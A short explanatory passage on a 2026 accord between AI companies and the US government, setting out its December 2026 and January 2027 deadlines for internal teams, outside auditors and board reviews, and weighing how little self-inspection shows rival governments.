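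By early December the government had set dates but no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a White House statement on a 3 December meeting and lists SpaceX as a signatory, whereas earlier accounts name xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

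These dates make the accord easier to test than it was in September, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies are committing to inspect themselves, and a rival government would learn little from that about whether any of them would hold back a dangerous system.
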